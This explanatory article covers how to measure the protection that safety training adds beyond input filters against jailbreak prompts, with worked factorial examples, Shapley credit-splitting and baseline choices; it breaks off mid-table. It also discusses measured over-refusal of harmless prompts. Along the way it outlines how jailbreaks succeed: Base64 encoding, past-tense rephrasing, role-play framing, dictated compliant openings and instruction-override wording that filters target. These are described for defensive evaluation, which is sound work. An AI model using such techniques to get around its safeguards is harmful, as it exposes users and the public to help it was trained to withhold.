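# Measuring how much safety training blocks jailbreak prompts beyond simple input filters

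## Safety training, jailbreak prompts and input filters

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or fraud. They enforce the rules partly through safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests or redirect them safely. Some users respond with jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Many operators therefore add an input filter, a separate component that inspects each prompt and can block it before it reaches the model. Both defences act on the same prompts, so measuring how well the training works requires separating its effect from the filter's.

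### The path of a prompt

When a user sends a jailbreak prompt to a system with all the usual defences, an input filter checks it first. If the filter blocks the prompt, the user gets a stock message and the model never runs. Otherwise the prompt goes to the model, which may refuse because of its safety training or may begin to answer. An output filter then checks what the model wrote, and whatever passes reaches the user. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) describes several designs for output filters: some check the finished reply, some monitor the text as it appears and cut it off, and some make the model try again until a reply passes.

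For its GPT-Live-1 voice models, OpenAI reports both training for safe responses and checks on inputs and outputs. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert review for policymakers, calls combining safeguards defence-in-depth, because when one fails, another may hold. Companies mostly keep the exact arrangement of their safeguards secret, so earlier researchers, whose work Dhahbi and Thimmaraju build on, had to infer the filters inside commercial chatbots from how long the replies took.

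A refusal by the model and a stock message from a filter can look identical to an outside observer. The operator can use logs to distinguish them, but the logs don't record how the model would have responded to a prompt that the filter stopped.

### How a model learns to refuse

A safety-trained language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text, much of it from the web. That text includes instructions for causing harm. Developers next train the model to follow users' instructions. If they stop there, the result is a helpful-only model, which answers harmful requests as readily as any others. Safety training suppresses what the model learned from the harmful text but doesn't erase it.

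The plainest form of safety training uses examples. The developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals and adjusts the model until it gives those refusals a high probability. Training on refusals alone produces a model that refuses far too much, so developers mix in harmless prompts with proper answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training should minimise as

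L = α × (loss on refusals of harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless prompts)

Each loss is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight on refusing.

In preference training, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the model is trained to produce replies like those they pick. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores replies. They then use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judgement by having the model criticise its own replies against a list of written principles.

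Newer methods teach models the safety rules more directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules in front of each prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and deleted the rules from the records. Training on these records taught the model to recall the rules without being shown them. OpenAI then trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

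*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a change to the reward used to train GPT-5. The new reward is r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1. A dangerous reply gets no reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little. The model can get a higher reward by offering the harmless part of an answer, or an alternative. OpenAI judges its later model GPT-6 Astra partly on how safely it responds to unsafe requests, as well as on needless refusals. A response that blocks a jailbreak may therefore contain no refusal.

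### How a pattern filter works

Input filters range from word lists to language models trained to assess prompts sent to other models. The simplest are pattern filters, which check the prompt for fixed words or text patterns without analyzing its meaning. Programmers usually write these patterns as regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of strings.

The operator of a cinema chatbot that must not give away plots might block prompts that match the pattern `reveal.*ending`, which means "reveal", then any characters, then "ending". This filter stops "Please reveal the ending of tonight's film" but passes "Who turns out to be the murderer tonight?", which asks for the same thing in other words. It also stops a parent who writes "Don't reveal the ending, but is it too frightening for a ten-year-old?", which is a false refusal because the parent wanted nothing forbidden.

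Maiorano (2026), in *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, used a filter with nine patterns that target the wording of well-known jailbreak prompts, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. One pattern matches the words "grandma" and "grandmother" because some jailbreak prompts make an emotional appeal involving a grandmother. It would also match harmless requests, such as one for a grandmother's soup recipe.

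### Why the two defences may overlap

A filter that matches strings and a model that has learned to recognise harm should catch different prompts. How much the prompts differ depends on what the model learned, and there is good evidence that refusal depends partly on particular words.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one unrelated, harm-related word to the end of harmful prompts. On 130 prompts that all eight of their models had answered, this raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested harmless prompts that the models had refused. Replacing a single word with a synonym, without changing the meaning, lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points.

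Xue and colleagues traced refusals of harmless prompts to the training examples. They used a language model to remove the harmful content from training prompts, leaving harmless ones such as a question about legally retrieving documents from a filing cabinet. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused under 4% of these stripped prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples carried four fifths of the weight in training, the model still refused 71% of the stripped prompts, but only 45% of the loosest paraphrases. The model refused more often when the wording was closer to the training data.

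The same thing can happen with jailbreak wording. If the training data contain well-known jailbreak templates, the model may learn to refuse the templates themselves, which a pattern filter would also block. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports what looks like a case of this in Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model that had apparently been trained against harmful role play. Every role-play attack tested on the model failed, but it also refused a harmless request wrapped in the same role-play text, much as a filter would have. For each harmful request, at least one other kind of attack succeeded.

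A safety-trained model can also refuse prompts that no pattern written for ordinary English would match. OpenAI gives an example in which its o1 model received a request in a letter-substitution cipher, decoded it, recognised the attempt at evasion and refused. Safety training and input filters therefore overlap only partly, and the extent of the overlap has to be measured.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

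Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreak prompts work, and these are still the usual starting point.

One proposed cause of successful jailbreaks is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other, for instance by including an innocent-looking instruction about the form of the reply that the model can't follow if it refuses. This conflict is built into the training. The reinforcement learning objective behind OpenAI's early chat models included a penalty for drifting from the original model and a term for predicting ordinary text well, so safety was one of several aims.

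Wei and colleagues tested an attack that dictated a compliant opening for the reply against a control that dictated only a greeting. On GPT-4, the attack succeeded on about seven of 32 harmful requests (22%) and the control on about two (6%). The difference is in the expected direction but is too small to be strong evidence on its own. They also could not inspect the commercial models' internals, and described their confirmation as indirect.

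The other cause Wei and colleagues identified was mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a vast range of text and its refusals from a much narrower range, so it can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions written in Base64. The more capable GPT-4 could, and it showed fewer safeguards than it did in plain English. They concluded that larger models would not fix the problem and might make it worse.

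Unlike a safety-trained model, a pattern filter has no competing aims, so clever instructions cannot override it. But it barely generalizes, because it blocks only prompts that match the patterns its author wrote down.

Later researchers have continued to classify jailbreaks by these two causes. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) groups its jailbreak tests this way, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does the same with attacks. Other researchers have looked for the causes directly.

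The evidence for mismatched generalization has held up well. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that refusals carried over to other languages and some encodings but often failed when requests were rephrased in the past tense. Training on past-tense examples could fix this, but such fixes may not extend to other kinds of prompt. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), safety tuning on three kinds of unfinished prompt increased vulnerability to most of the untrained kinds. Deliberative alignment was partly an attempt at a more general fix, since a model taught the rules should need fewer examples, and OpenAI reported strong generalization to unfamiliar cases. Yet o3, which was trained with that method, still responded to surface wording. Yuan and colleagues show that it fully answered a neutrally phrased technical question about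 igniting pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information.

The competing objectives explanation now has support from inside the models. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that exploit a model's tendency to continue a text already begun. They found that some attention heads, small components that move information between positions in the text, favoured refusing and others favoured continuing. In a 2023 Llama 2 model, amplifying three of the refusing heads cut attack success on one set of prompts from 16% to 4%, while amplifying three of the continuing heads raised it from 16% to 64%. This evidence is more direct than Wei and colleagues could give, though it covers one family of attacks on two small, older models.

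Other work shows that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared harmful and harmless requests inside the same role-play text. The model's internal states differed clearly between the two at the request, but the difference faded where the reply begins. When the researchers reversed selected changes there, the model refused again. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar result without an attacker. Models given extra training in mathematical and other reasoning complied with 60% to 95% of harmful requests on a standard test, yet labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked. These findings are more consistent with competing objectives than with a failure to recognise harm. They also mean that a model's ability to recognise a harmful prompt is poor evidence that it will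 block one.

### What a block rate leaves open

Suppose a system with a pattern filter and a safety-trained model blocks 70% of the jailbreak prompts in a test. That figure alone does not show how much the training contributed. The model might have answered all of the blocked prompts if the filter had not stopped them, or it might have refused the same 70% without a filter.

The simplest experiment that could tell these cases apart switches each defence on and off, and sends the same prompts through all four combinations:

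| | Safety training off | Safety training on |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter off** | No defence | Training alone |
| **Filter on** | Filter alone | Both defences |

Any output filter stays off throughout so that its blocks aren't counted with the others. The experimenter then compares block rates, the share of attack prompts that get no harmful help. The effect of training is measured once without the input filter and once with it. The two results can differ because, with the filter on, the model receives only the prompts that got through.

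An experimenter can easily switch off the filter; Maiorano did it with a single setting. Safety training can't be switched off this way because it is part of the model's learned parameters, so the experimenter must choose something else as the baseline. A base model, a helpful-only model and a dummy program that echoes the prompt would each set a different baseline. The cleanest comparison uses two models that share everything except the safety training. A developer can build such a pair, and Yuan and colleagues came close when they trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training. Outsiders can rarely do the same with a commercial model.

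Other design choices can change the result just as much. A longer list of filter patterns leaves fewer jailbreak prompts that only the training can block. If the experimenter selects only prompts that match no pattern, the filter alone is guaranteed to block nothing. A scoring rule that looks for stock refusal phrases will miss the safe partial answers that newer models learn to give, and will therefore underestimate the training's effect. The experimenter also has to decide how many prompts to use and how often to repeat each one, and should include some that are known to trigger a block. Without those, a finding of no difference could mean that the experiment could not detect one.

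## What it means for safety training to add protection

The two-by-two design gives two measures of what safety training adds, one without the filter and one behind it. Let N be the block rate with no defence, T the rate with training alone, F the rate with the filter alone and B the rate with both. Then

standalone contribution = T − N

added contribution = B − F

Both are differences in percentage points. Medical statisticians make the same distinction in factorial trials, where patients receive one treatment, another, both or neither. *Estimands for factorial trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2022) treats the effect of treatment A without treatment B and its effect alongside B as separate estimands, the exact quantities a study sets out to estimate. The two effects are certain to be equal only if the treatments don't interact, so "the effect of A" is ambiguous. *Guidance for protocol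 content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) asks trialists to state which effect they mean.

Someone assessing safety training must likewise choose between measuring its added contribution and its standalone contribution. An operator who will keep the filter anyway needs to know the added contribution, but a developer who publishes a model for others to run needs to know the standalone contribution, because people who download the model can leave the filter out.

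Few experiments include all four conditions. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a safety-trained model only behind a pattern filter, which makes it impossible to estimate how much the training blocks on its own. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences against 19 attacks in what they present as the first systematic study of defences in combination. They list training as a stage of defence but vary only the components around the model.

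### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter sends 1,000 jailbreak prompts through all four conditions. The filter blocks 200 of them. With the filter off, the safety-trained model refuses 600, including 150 of the 200 that the filter would block. The same model without safety training refuses 50, including 10 of those 200.

With both defences on, the filter blocks 200 prompts and the trained model refuses another 450, for a total of 650. With the filter in front of the untrained model, the filter blocks 200 and the model refuses another 40, for a total of 240.

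| | Safety training off | Safety training on | Contribution of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter off** | 50 (5%) | 600 (60%) | 55 points |
| **Filter on** | 240 (24%) | 650 (65%) | 41 points |
| **Contribution of filter** | 19 points | 5 points | |

Training contributes 55 points alone and 41 behind the filter. The 14-point difference comes from the 200 prompts the filter blocks. Without the filter, the trained model would refuse 150 of them and the untrained model 10, a gain of 140 prompts. With the filter, neither model receives those prompts, so training adds nothing there. The filter's contribution is also 14 points smaller with training, falling from 19 on the untrained model to 5 on the trained one.

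Training can therefore act only on the prompts that the filter lets through. Here the filter lets through 800 of 1,000 prompts, and the untrained model already refuses 40 of those, so training can add at most 76 percentage points. If the filter blocked 97% of the attack suite, training could add at most 3 points. A small added contribution may reflect how well the filter happens to suit the attack suite rather than how well the training works.

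The measured gain also depends on which prompts the experimenter counts. Among the 800 prompts that pass the filter, the trained model refuses 56% and the untrained model 5%, a difference of 51 points. The 41-point figure reflects the same 410 extra refusals as a share of all 1,000 prompts. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who doesn't know the denominators could easily take them for different results.

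### Dividing the credit

A defence's share of the blocks in the operator's logs doesn't measure how much protection it adds. With both defences on, the filter made 200 of the 650 blocks, or 31%, and the model made the other 69%. But removing the filter would lower the block rate by only 5 percentage points, because the trained model would itself refuse three quarters of the prompts the filter had been blocking.

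In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) calculated shares like these for WildGuard, a guard model (a language model trained to classify prompts as safe or harmful). WildGuard can only read text, so it produced none of the system's refusals when the harmful request was in an image. It produced 41% to 45% of refusals when it received encoded attacks as an attacker would send them, and 99% when it could read the plain request behind each attack, which no deployed guard could do. Zhang and colleagues note that the share measures how many of the system's refusals come from the guard, not how much harm the guard prevents. To measure that, they compare attack success with and without the guard.

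This overlap also occurs with harmless prompts. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) examined ten pairings of a guard and a model, and in all ten, adding the guard raised total false refusals by less than the number of prompts the guard blocked. The guards disproportionately blocked prompts that the model would have refused anyway, so the model's own refusals fell by 4.5 to 41 points.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a more principled way to divide the credit. A component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible order of adding the components. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, use it to score jailbreak attacks by how much they help as material for building defences. They point out that an attack adds little after another that exposes the same weakness, and the same is true of two defences that block the same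 prompts.

Two defences can be added in only two orders. Training contributes 55 points if it comes first and 41 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 48. The filter contributes 19 or 5, so its value is 12. The main attraction of Shapley values is that they sum to the total gain, which here is the 60-point rise from no defence (5%) to both (65%). The standalone contributions sum to 74 instead of 60, and the contributions when each defence is added second sum to 46.

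The Shapley value's weakness is that it averages training's contribution with and without the filter, while an operator runs only one of those setups. If a different test gave block rates of 2% with no defence and 98% with the filter, the training or both, training would add 96 points alone and nothing behind the filter, and its Shapley value would again be 48. An operator who already had that filter could drop the training without lowering the block rate on this attack suite. In the worked example, dropping the training would lower it by 41 points.

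For two defences, the Shapley value equals the average effect that trial statisticians get by comparing everyone who received a treatment with everyone who didn't. Kahan and colleagues warn that this analysis relies on the treatments not interacting, but two defences do interact when they block many of the same prompts.

The interaction can have a score of its own:

interaction = B − T − F + N

In the worked example this is 65 − 60 − 24 + 5, or −14 points. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends Shapley's method to score combinations as well as single components. Here the index gives 55 to training, 19 to the filter and −14 to the pair. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) also notes that ordinary Shapley values leave such effects out. With only two defences, though, an experimenter can report all four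 block rates so that readers can do the subtraction.

### Overlap and chance

The 14-point loss in the worked example has two sources. Even if the filter picked its 200 prompts at random, it would remove a fifth of the prompts that training could act on, cutting training's contribution from 55 points to 44. The other 3 points are lost because the filter and training overlap more than chance would predict. The trained model refuses 75% of the filtered prompts but only 60% of all prompts.

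When there are many defences, the probability that they all fail depends heavily on how correlated their failures are. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

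For two layers that receive the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. A prompt breaches a layer when it gets past it. If p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates, then

share breaching both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of breach. It is zero when the layers fail independently and positive when they tend to fail on the same prompts. In the worked example, 80% of prompts get past the filter and 40% get past the trained model. If the layers failed independently, 32% would get past both. The actual share is 35%, so ρ is about 0.15.

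Alotaibi and Ahmed note that even when the correlation between the two layers (ρ) is positive, the second layer still helps whenever it blocks something that the first lets through. The size of ρ is also hard to interpret. If the filter blocked only prompts that the trained model would refuse, it would add nothing to the trained model, yet ρ would be only 0.41, because the correlation can't reach 1 unless both layers have the same breach rate.

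Whether two defences seem to interact also depends on the scale. Luo and Han score a defence by the percentage reduction in attack success. If every unblocked prompt counts as a success, training in the worked example cuts attack success by 58% without the filter (from 95% to 40%) and by 54% with it (from 76% to 35%). These reductions are nearly equal, although in percentage points they are 55 and 41. Kahan and colleagues give an invented trial in which a treatment halves the odds of a bad outcome both with and without a second treatment. In percentage points, its effect is about 17 without the second treatment and 4 with it. Percentage points suit an operator who wants to know how many attacks a defence stops, while a ratio is better for judging whether the defence works equally well on whatever reaches it.

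### Three ways for safeguards to fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed wanted to know whether real safeguards fail independently, as people who stack them often assume. They surrounded Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with seven:

- two filters that look for unusual strings of text
- a guard model
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal states
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
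- a method that runs the model on several slightly altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote

The researchers then used an automated search to generate jailbreak prompts for 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They ran a separate search against each safeguard, tailored to how that safeguard works, and repeated everything three times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed define separate estimands for three senses in which safeguards can "fail together". Behaviour-level co-vulnerability concerns whether an attacker can obtain the same harmful behaviour past two safeguards, using a different prompt for each. Prompt-level co-failure, which the formula above describes, concerns whether both safeguards let through the same prompt. The assembled-stack residual is the attack success rate against all the layers running together. None of the three can substitute for another. For example, an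 attacker might get the same behaviour past each of two safeguards, but only with prompts that the other would block.

A two-by-two experiment with a fixed attack suite measures how often the prompts in that suite cause failures. So the worked example doesn't predict what would happen if attackers adapted to the whole system, perhaps by avoiding every phrase on the filter's list.

Excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The researchers also ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards. Because the search is partly random, the runs didn't succeed on exactly the same requests, and the correlation between runs averaged 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this average by more than 0.026, while the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094, so the correlations between safeguards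 do not by themselves show a serious shared weakness.

Most of the apparent shared weakness was therefore present before anyone installed a safeguard. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards weren't independent, but the experiment gave no reason to blame any particular pairing. Without the repeated attack on the undefended model, the researchers could easily have concluded that a particular pairing was to blame.

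The researchers next pooled the 800 prompts from the seven searches against safeguards and the one search against the undefended model, and tested every safeguard on all of them. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also used an undefended model as a baseline, comparing its breaches with each safeguard's on the same prompts to see how much the safeguard changed. Four of the seven safeguards had correlations with the undefended model between 0.94 and 1, so they did almost nothing. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts and had a correlation of only 0.07.

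Finally, the researchers attacked the layers together, leaving the guard model out of the main test because its strength would have hidden the effect of the others. The remaining six layers let through 57% of attempts. The best of the six had let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five blocked about 7 percentage points more.

The six safeguards together gave less protection than the researchers had predicted from attacking each one separately. They predicted a breach rate of 47% by counting only the requests that had succeeded against all six in those separate attacks. Treating the safeguards as independent and multiplying their breach rates would have predicted about 14%. The four pairs of safeguards they attacked also did worse than predicted, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

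Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between layers. Some layers do interact, since the assembled seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. But chance in the attack could also explain much of the shortfall. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on about 74% of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%. Requiring success in both runs therefore lowers the predicted breach rate by 7 points even with no safeguards. The shortfalls for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points, including the pair of text filters, which between them had blocked only 7 of the 800 shared prompts.

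Their practical advice that an operator has to attack a stack to learn how well it performs still holds despite this objection. The result also depends on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of attempts by the original search but 19% when a language model rewrote the prompts, even though the second attack tried about a thirtieth as many candidates.

These figures come from small open models released in 2023, and the researchers varied the safeguards around each model but not its training. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much protection safety training adds to a current system. The distinctions and the undefended control are just as useful for measuring the effect of training.

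### Why a block is not yet protection

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. One of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, or 64%, but most of those would have failed anyway, and its breaches had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the model alone. One of the text filters blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded, so its correlation with the model alone was just 0.52. The filter was the better safeguard even though it blocked fewer prompts.

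Zhang and colleagues found the same thing with different guards and models. They put WildGuard in front of two models and sent each 100 harmful requests in plain text. WildGuard blocked all 100 both times, which cut attack success from 5% to 0% on InternVL3 and from 45% to 0% on Pixtral. A second guard, Llama Guard 3, blocked 81 of the 100. This cut attack success on Pixtral from 45% to 9% but had no measurable effect on InternVL3, where it stayed at 5%.

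A block is evidence of protection only if the prompt would otherwise have obtained harmful help, so both contributions are calculated as differences. In the worked example, the trained model refuses 600 prompts, but only 550 count toward training's contribution because the other 50 would have failed without any training. Behind the filter, the model refuses 450 prompts, of which 410 count.

A weak attack suite limits how much protection a defence can add. If 90% of the prompts would fail against an undefended model, no defence can add more than 10 percentage points. In a system that blocks 95% of them, the filter and safety training together add at most 5 points.

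## Choosing the no-defence baseline

Measuring either contribution means comparing the trained model with a stand-in that has had no safety training, and the choice of stand-in can change the result a great deal. In the worked example, training raised the block rate from 5% to 60%, a standalone contribution of 55 points. That contribution would be 60 points if the stand-in were a program that can't refuse anything, and 10 points if it were a base model that failed to help with half the prompts.

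There are five main candidates:

| Baseline | What the comparison isolates | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stub that echoes each prompt | Nothing about training; it tests the filter and the scoring | Everything, since there is no model |
| Base model | All training after pretraining | Instruction following, chat format, ability to give a usable answer |
| Helpful-only model | Safety training | Little, if the developer kept the rest of the training the same |
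| Model whose refusals someone removed afterwards | The refusals that the removal reached | Sometimes the quality of answers |
| Earlier training checkpoint | All training between the two checkpoints | Anything else the model learned in between |

### What a stub can test

A stub is a short program that takes the model's place and returns every prompt unchanged. It never refuses, so its block rate is 0%. This makes it a good check on the test setup, because any block recorded with the filter off indicates a fault in the test program or the scoring. With the filter on, every block must come from the filter.

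In 2026, some experimenters used a stub that echoes each prompt as their no-defence baseline. Its 0% block rate doesn't measure anything about language models, because the stub would score the same on prompts that no model would ever have answered. The score also depends on the scoring rule. A judge who looks for refusals will find none, but a judge who checks whether the reply gave harmful help will count every prompt as blocked, since repeating a prompt gives no help.

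Using the stub's 0% as the block rate with no defence amounts to assuming that a model without safety training refuses nothing.

### Refusals by base models

Many base models refuse some harmful requests without any safety training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) sent 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat version of each. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. On these requests, everything the developers did after pretraining added 42 points, less than half of what a comparison with a stub that refuses nothing would suggest. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random. The researchers counted a refusal only when the reply opened with a stock phrase, so the 48% may be an underestimate.

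LLaMA 1 7B, one of the three models, refused about half the requests even though its training text predates late 2022. ChatGPT's refusals have been spreading across the web and into training data only since then, so they can't explain this model's behaviour. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some claimed not to know or understand, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. The discussion of the results includes the suggestion that the model refuses because people write "sorry, I can't help with that" very often online.

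Readers also questioned whether recent base models are really base models. Qwen2's developers included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in pretraining, and Gemma 2's developers filtered out unsafe material. Such models may already have had what amounts to some safety training.

Later measurements confirm that base models refuse some harmful requests, and show that refusal rates vary widely between models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before any further training, Llama-3-8B refused 48% of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. On a second set of requests, the same models complied with 48%, 33% and 42% respectively, so each failed to comply with more than half of that set despite having no safety training after pretraining.

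Some of those failures are probably incompetence. A base model continues text, so the experimenter has to present each request as part of a dialogue, and the wording of that frame strongly affects the response. In a follow-up to the work by Kissane and colleagues, the older base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the frame contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused 100% when the frame began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals were claims that it didn't understand or wasn't able to comply. The Gemma 2 base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when the researchers used the frame designed for its chat version.

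A judge of harmful help would score a base model's useless replies as blocks, along with its refusals. This matters because learning to follow instructions makes a model better at giving harmful help, and safety training then suppresses much of that help. A comparison with a base model measures only the net effect, which may be small even where safety training has prevented a great deal of harmful help. An experimenter who uses a base model should at least count refusals and useless replies separately.

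### An early comparison with human attackers

A study from 2022 shows one way to handle the format problem. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, turned plain language models into chatbots by placing a single example conversation in front of each dialogue. They compared this baseline with three protected versions:

- the same model with 14 example conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
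- a version that wrote 16 replies each time and offered only the two that an automatic scorer rated least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback

The researchers recruited 324 people, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies. They assigned the attackers to versions of the model at random and didn't tell them which one they were talking to. This removes a problem that affects many comparisons, since attackers who know a model is unprotected may attack it differently.

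The 14 examples made no discernible difference. This surprised the researchers, who had earlier found that the same examples reduced toxic output on a fixed set of prompts. It also contrasts with the Pythia result, where changing the introduction raised refusals from 13% to 100%. A likely explanation is that framing changes how a model answers a plain request but stops working when a person keeps trying. If so, a base model's refusals of plain requests poorly predict how many jailbreak prompts it would block.

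The safety-trained models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while the plain models did not. This is the study's best-known result, but it appears only in the automatic harmlessness scores, which the training had taught the models to raise. The attackers' own ratings of their success show no clear trend with size. The models are also several generations old, so the study's design is now more useful than its numbers.

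### Safety training inside pretraining

Base models have since become harder to use as baselines, because some developers now teach safety during pretraining itself. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested base models on unsafe prompts. Attacks succeeded 44% of the time after standard pretraining and 11% after a safety-focused version. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), two forms of pretraining with regular reflection on safety cut attack success on base models from 9.9% to 2.9% and 1.0%. (The starting points of 44% and 9.9% come from different models and tests, so the difference between them means little.)

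If a developer uses such a method, the base model has already had some safety training. Subtracting its block rate from the finished model's would leave out the effect of that earlier training. The right baseline is then a model with ordinary pretraining, as in these two experiments, but only someone who can afford to pretrain a model twice can build it.

### Varying the amount of safety data

A helpful-only model, such as the one OpenAI starts from in deliberative alignment, avoids most of these difficulties because it uses the same chat format as the trained model and follows instructions equally well.

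*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model family of that name, describes an experiment that compared a helpful-only model with versions given increasing amounts of safety training. Meta trained six versions of the same pretrained model, each on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, average safety scores rose and the least safe replies gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed level.

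Comparing six versions like this is more convincing than comparing two, because an accidental difference between two models could explain a single gap but is unlikely to produce steady improvement across all six. However, Meta scored the replies with its own reward models and didn't count how many attacks each version blocked, so the results can't be used to calculate how many percentage points safety training adds to the block rate.

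Meta counted false refusals, which rose with the amount of safety data. With all the safety data, the model still refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but it refused far more of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Over-caution was much more common in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), another early study, where a model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious answers to more than half the questions on a test of exaggerated safety.

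The benefit of more data also depends on the test prompts. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports that as developers add training examples of openly harmful requests, safety at first rises quickly on both openly and implicitly harmful prompts. It then keeps rising on openly harmful prompts but levels off on implicitly harmful ones. An experimenter who tested only implicitly harmful prompts, and compared two models trained with enough data to have passed that point, would find no benefit from the extra training.

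The same caution applies to studies that start with a finished model. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) gave four released Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models extra safety training, using jailbreak prompts that had worked on each of them. They then tested the models on topics and attack styles left out of the training. Attack success fell by 10% to 30%. In three of the models, most of the drop came from the first 2,000 examples, while in the fourth, Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success fell steadily as the data grew.

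The original developers had already given all four models safety training, so these figures measure the value of more safety training and provide little evidence about the value of the first round. On one of the four benchmarks, attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time before the extra training, so that training had very little room to lower the rate.

Model family mattered more than size. After training on 1,000 safety examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The largest Llama model's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose above 20% with nearly 4,000 examples, while the largest Qwen model's rate stayed stable even with 100,000. Because the same safety data can affect models so differently, a contribution measured on one family may not carry over to another.

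### Earlier checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and an earlier checkpoint makes a convenient baseline. Meta compared Llama 2 checkpoints from before and after it added adversarial prompts to the reinforcement learning. Safety scores rose and helpfulness scores held steady. Such a comparison is fair only if nothing else important changed between the checkpoints, but in commercial training other important changes usually occur.

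Using a mismatched checkpoint as the baseline can give very misleading results, as one experiment shows. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) gave three released models extra safety training by direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. They call the untouched models "base", although these already follow instructions. The training cut the success rate of a well-known role-play attack from 41% to 3%, and that of an attack that discourages refusals from 29% to 2%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21% to 28%, and scores on general tests of ability changed little.

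The researchers then trained both the untouched and the safety-trained models further on ordinary, harmless instructions. This weakened the safety of both:

| Success of the role-play attack | Without extra safety training | With extra safety training | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
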